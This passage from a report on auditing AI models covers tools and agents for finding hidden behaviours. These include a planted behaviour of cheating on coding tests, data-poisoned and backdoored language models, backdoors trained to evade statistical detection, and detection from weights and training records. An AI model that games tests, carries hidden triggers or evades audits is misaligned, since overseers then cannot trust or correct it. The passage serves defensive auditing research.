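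Despite these results, the activations may still have contained useful information. In one case, the planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only on the tests. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator agent saw this clue but asked general questions about coding and never looked for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent does with it.

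Some tools also created false leads. Models whose activations had been pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. With the black-box tools, evidence also went unused until a second model did part of the work. When plain-text completion was offered without this help, the investigator didn't use it in two thirds of the runs.

A more capable investigator might therefore get more from white-box tools than Haiku did. The best black-box tools also require control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide.

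The success rates probably overstate how well the same agent would do in a real audit, where nobody would know whether any of its ten guesses was right. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually.

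### Poisoned models and the weights alone

Auditors can't always run a model safely. A model may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a specific trigger, which auditors might never think to try. If auditors could detect a backdoor from the weights alone, they wouldn't need to know its trigger.

In their replication study, Goworek and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find poisoned language models this way. Astra could open the weight files but couldn't run any code. In the first tests, they gave it two models of 190 million weights each to compare and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword.

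| Test | Astra's correct choices | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Poison mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poison added in extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run scams, compared with a harmless one | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, compared with a harmless one | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | 89% and 43% |

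An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. The 1% figure for the third test assumes 32 independent cases, but all 32 reused the same four adapters, so the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The two results in the last row come from runs with different amounts of reasoning.

Even when Astra chose correctly, it never found the keyword or described the harmful behaviour. Its evidence in the first test was a few rare tokens whose input weights had changed in the poisoned model but still looked untrained in the clean one. Astra wrongly thought these tokens were the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary and so included tokens that ordinary text almost never contains. As in the networks that play games, training had left a record in the weights of which inputs occurred.

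The poison added afterwards left only small changes across all the weights. Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that this model had learned to stop writing early. Goworek and colleagues don't regard 7 out of 10 as good evidence that it did better than chance.

Astra had a clean model for comparison and knew that exactly one of the two was poisoned. An auditor would rarely have both advantages. The tests were part of a three-day project, and the results are preliminary. AI models wrote most of the code, and nobody has independently reviewed it yet.

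In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model specifically to examine the weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights each. They trained it to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" about networks with harmless defects and no backdoors. To test it, they asked 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, and combined the answers into a suspicion score.

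AUC measures how reliably networks with backdoors scored higher than clean ones (guessing gives 0.5). It was 0.93 for triggers in the first position of the input. In a second test with four kinds of backdoor, it was 0.81 overall, and the table compares this result with the strongest hand-written statistical test.

| Backdoor | Statistical test | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
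| The same, trained to evade statistical tests | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, but much weaker | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The statistical test works well on the kinds of backdoor it suits and no better than guessing on the others. The oracle's best accuracy is lower, but its accuracy varies less between kinds of backdoor, which matters to an auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect.

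But its false alarms are a serious problem. At the setting that catches 94% of backdoors of the first kind, it flags 20% of clean networks. If 100 out of 10,000 networks had such a backdoor, it would flag 94 of them and 1,980 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct.

Kabra and colleagues also acknowledge that the oracle detects statistical signs that tend to accompany backdoors, not the mechanism itself. They had separately trained the same kind of model to simulate small transformers from their weights, and it was 99% accurate when outside code did part of the calculation. But starting from that model made backdoor detection worse (an AUC of 0.73). The method would also need a way to compress the weights of larger models, because feeding in more than a few million weights directly is impractical.

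Cryptographic results show that a model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient method can elicit. Even with better tools, then, an auditor who finds no hidden behaviour in the weights can't conclude that the model has none.

### Records of how a model was made

Training records can contain evidence that is hard to find in the weights. In the Turing Institute's tests, Astra never found the keyword that triggered the gibberish. Someone with the training files could have searched them for gibberish and looked for a word that kept appearing before it. A less conspicuous behaviour would be harder to trace this way, but the auditor would still be reading text rather than weights.

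Audits of widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues, who cite these audits, also recommend that auditors see the developer's internal test results so they can concentrate on what the developer didn't test. To check a claimed fix, auditors can compare the model's weights before and after it and inspect the data used for the extra training.

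For a small model, an auditor can also repeat the training. The perceptron that gave a clean record twice the weight of a home did so only because of its starting weights, which the finished scorecard doesn't contain. With those weights and the training examples in their original order, an auditor could reproduce the scorecard exactly and see that the extra weight did not come from the applicants' repayment histories. If the result didn't match, the auditor would know that the training records were incomplete or that somebody had changed the scorecard afterwards.

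Repeating the training of a large language model costs too much for an ordinary audit, but the auditor can ask for copies of the weights saved at different stages of training and check whether a behaviour appeared after the model was trained on a particular set of data. The auditor can also record a cryptographic hash of the audited file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing it with the hash of the file in use shows whether the company is running the model the auditor examined, though a model poisoned before the audit would pass this check.

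All of these checks depend on records the developer keeps, and a developer with something to hide could leave out a dataset or a training run. Casper and colleagues argue that a legal duty to document development, with penalties for breaking it, would make it easier to hold developers accountable. An auditor can also test the records against the model. For example, if a language model can continue a passage from a private document word for word, but that document is missing from the list of training data, the list is probably incomplete.
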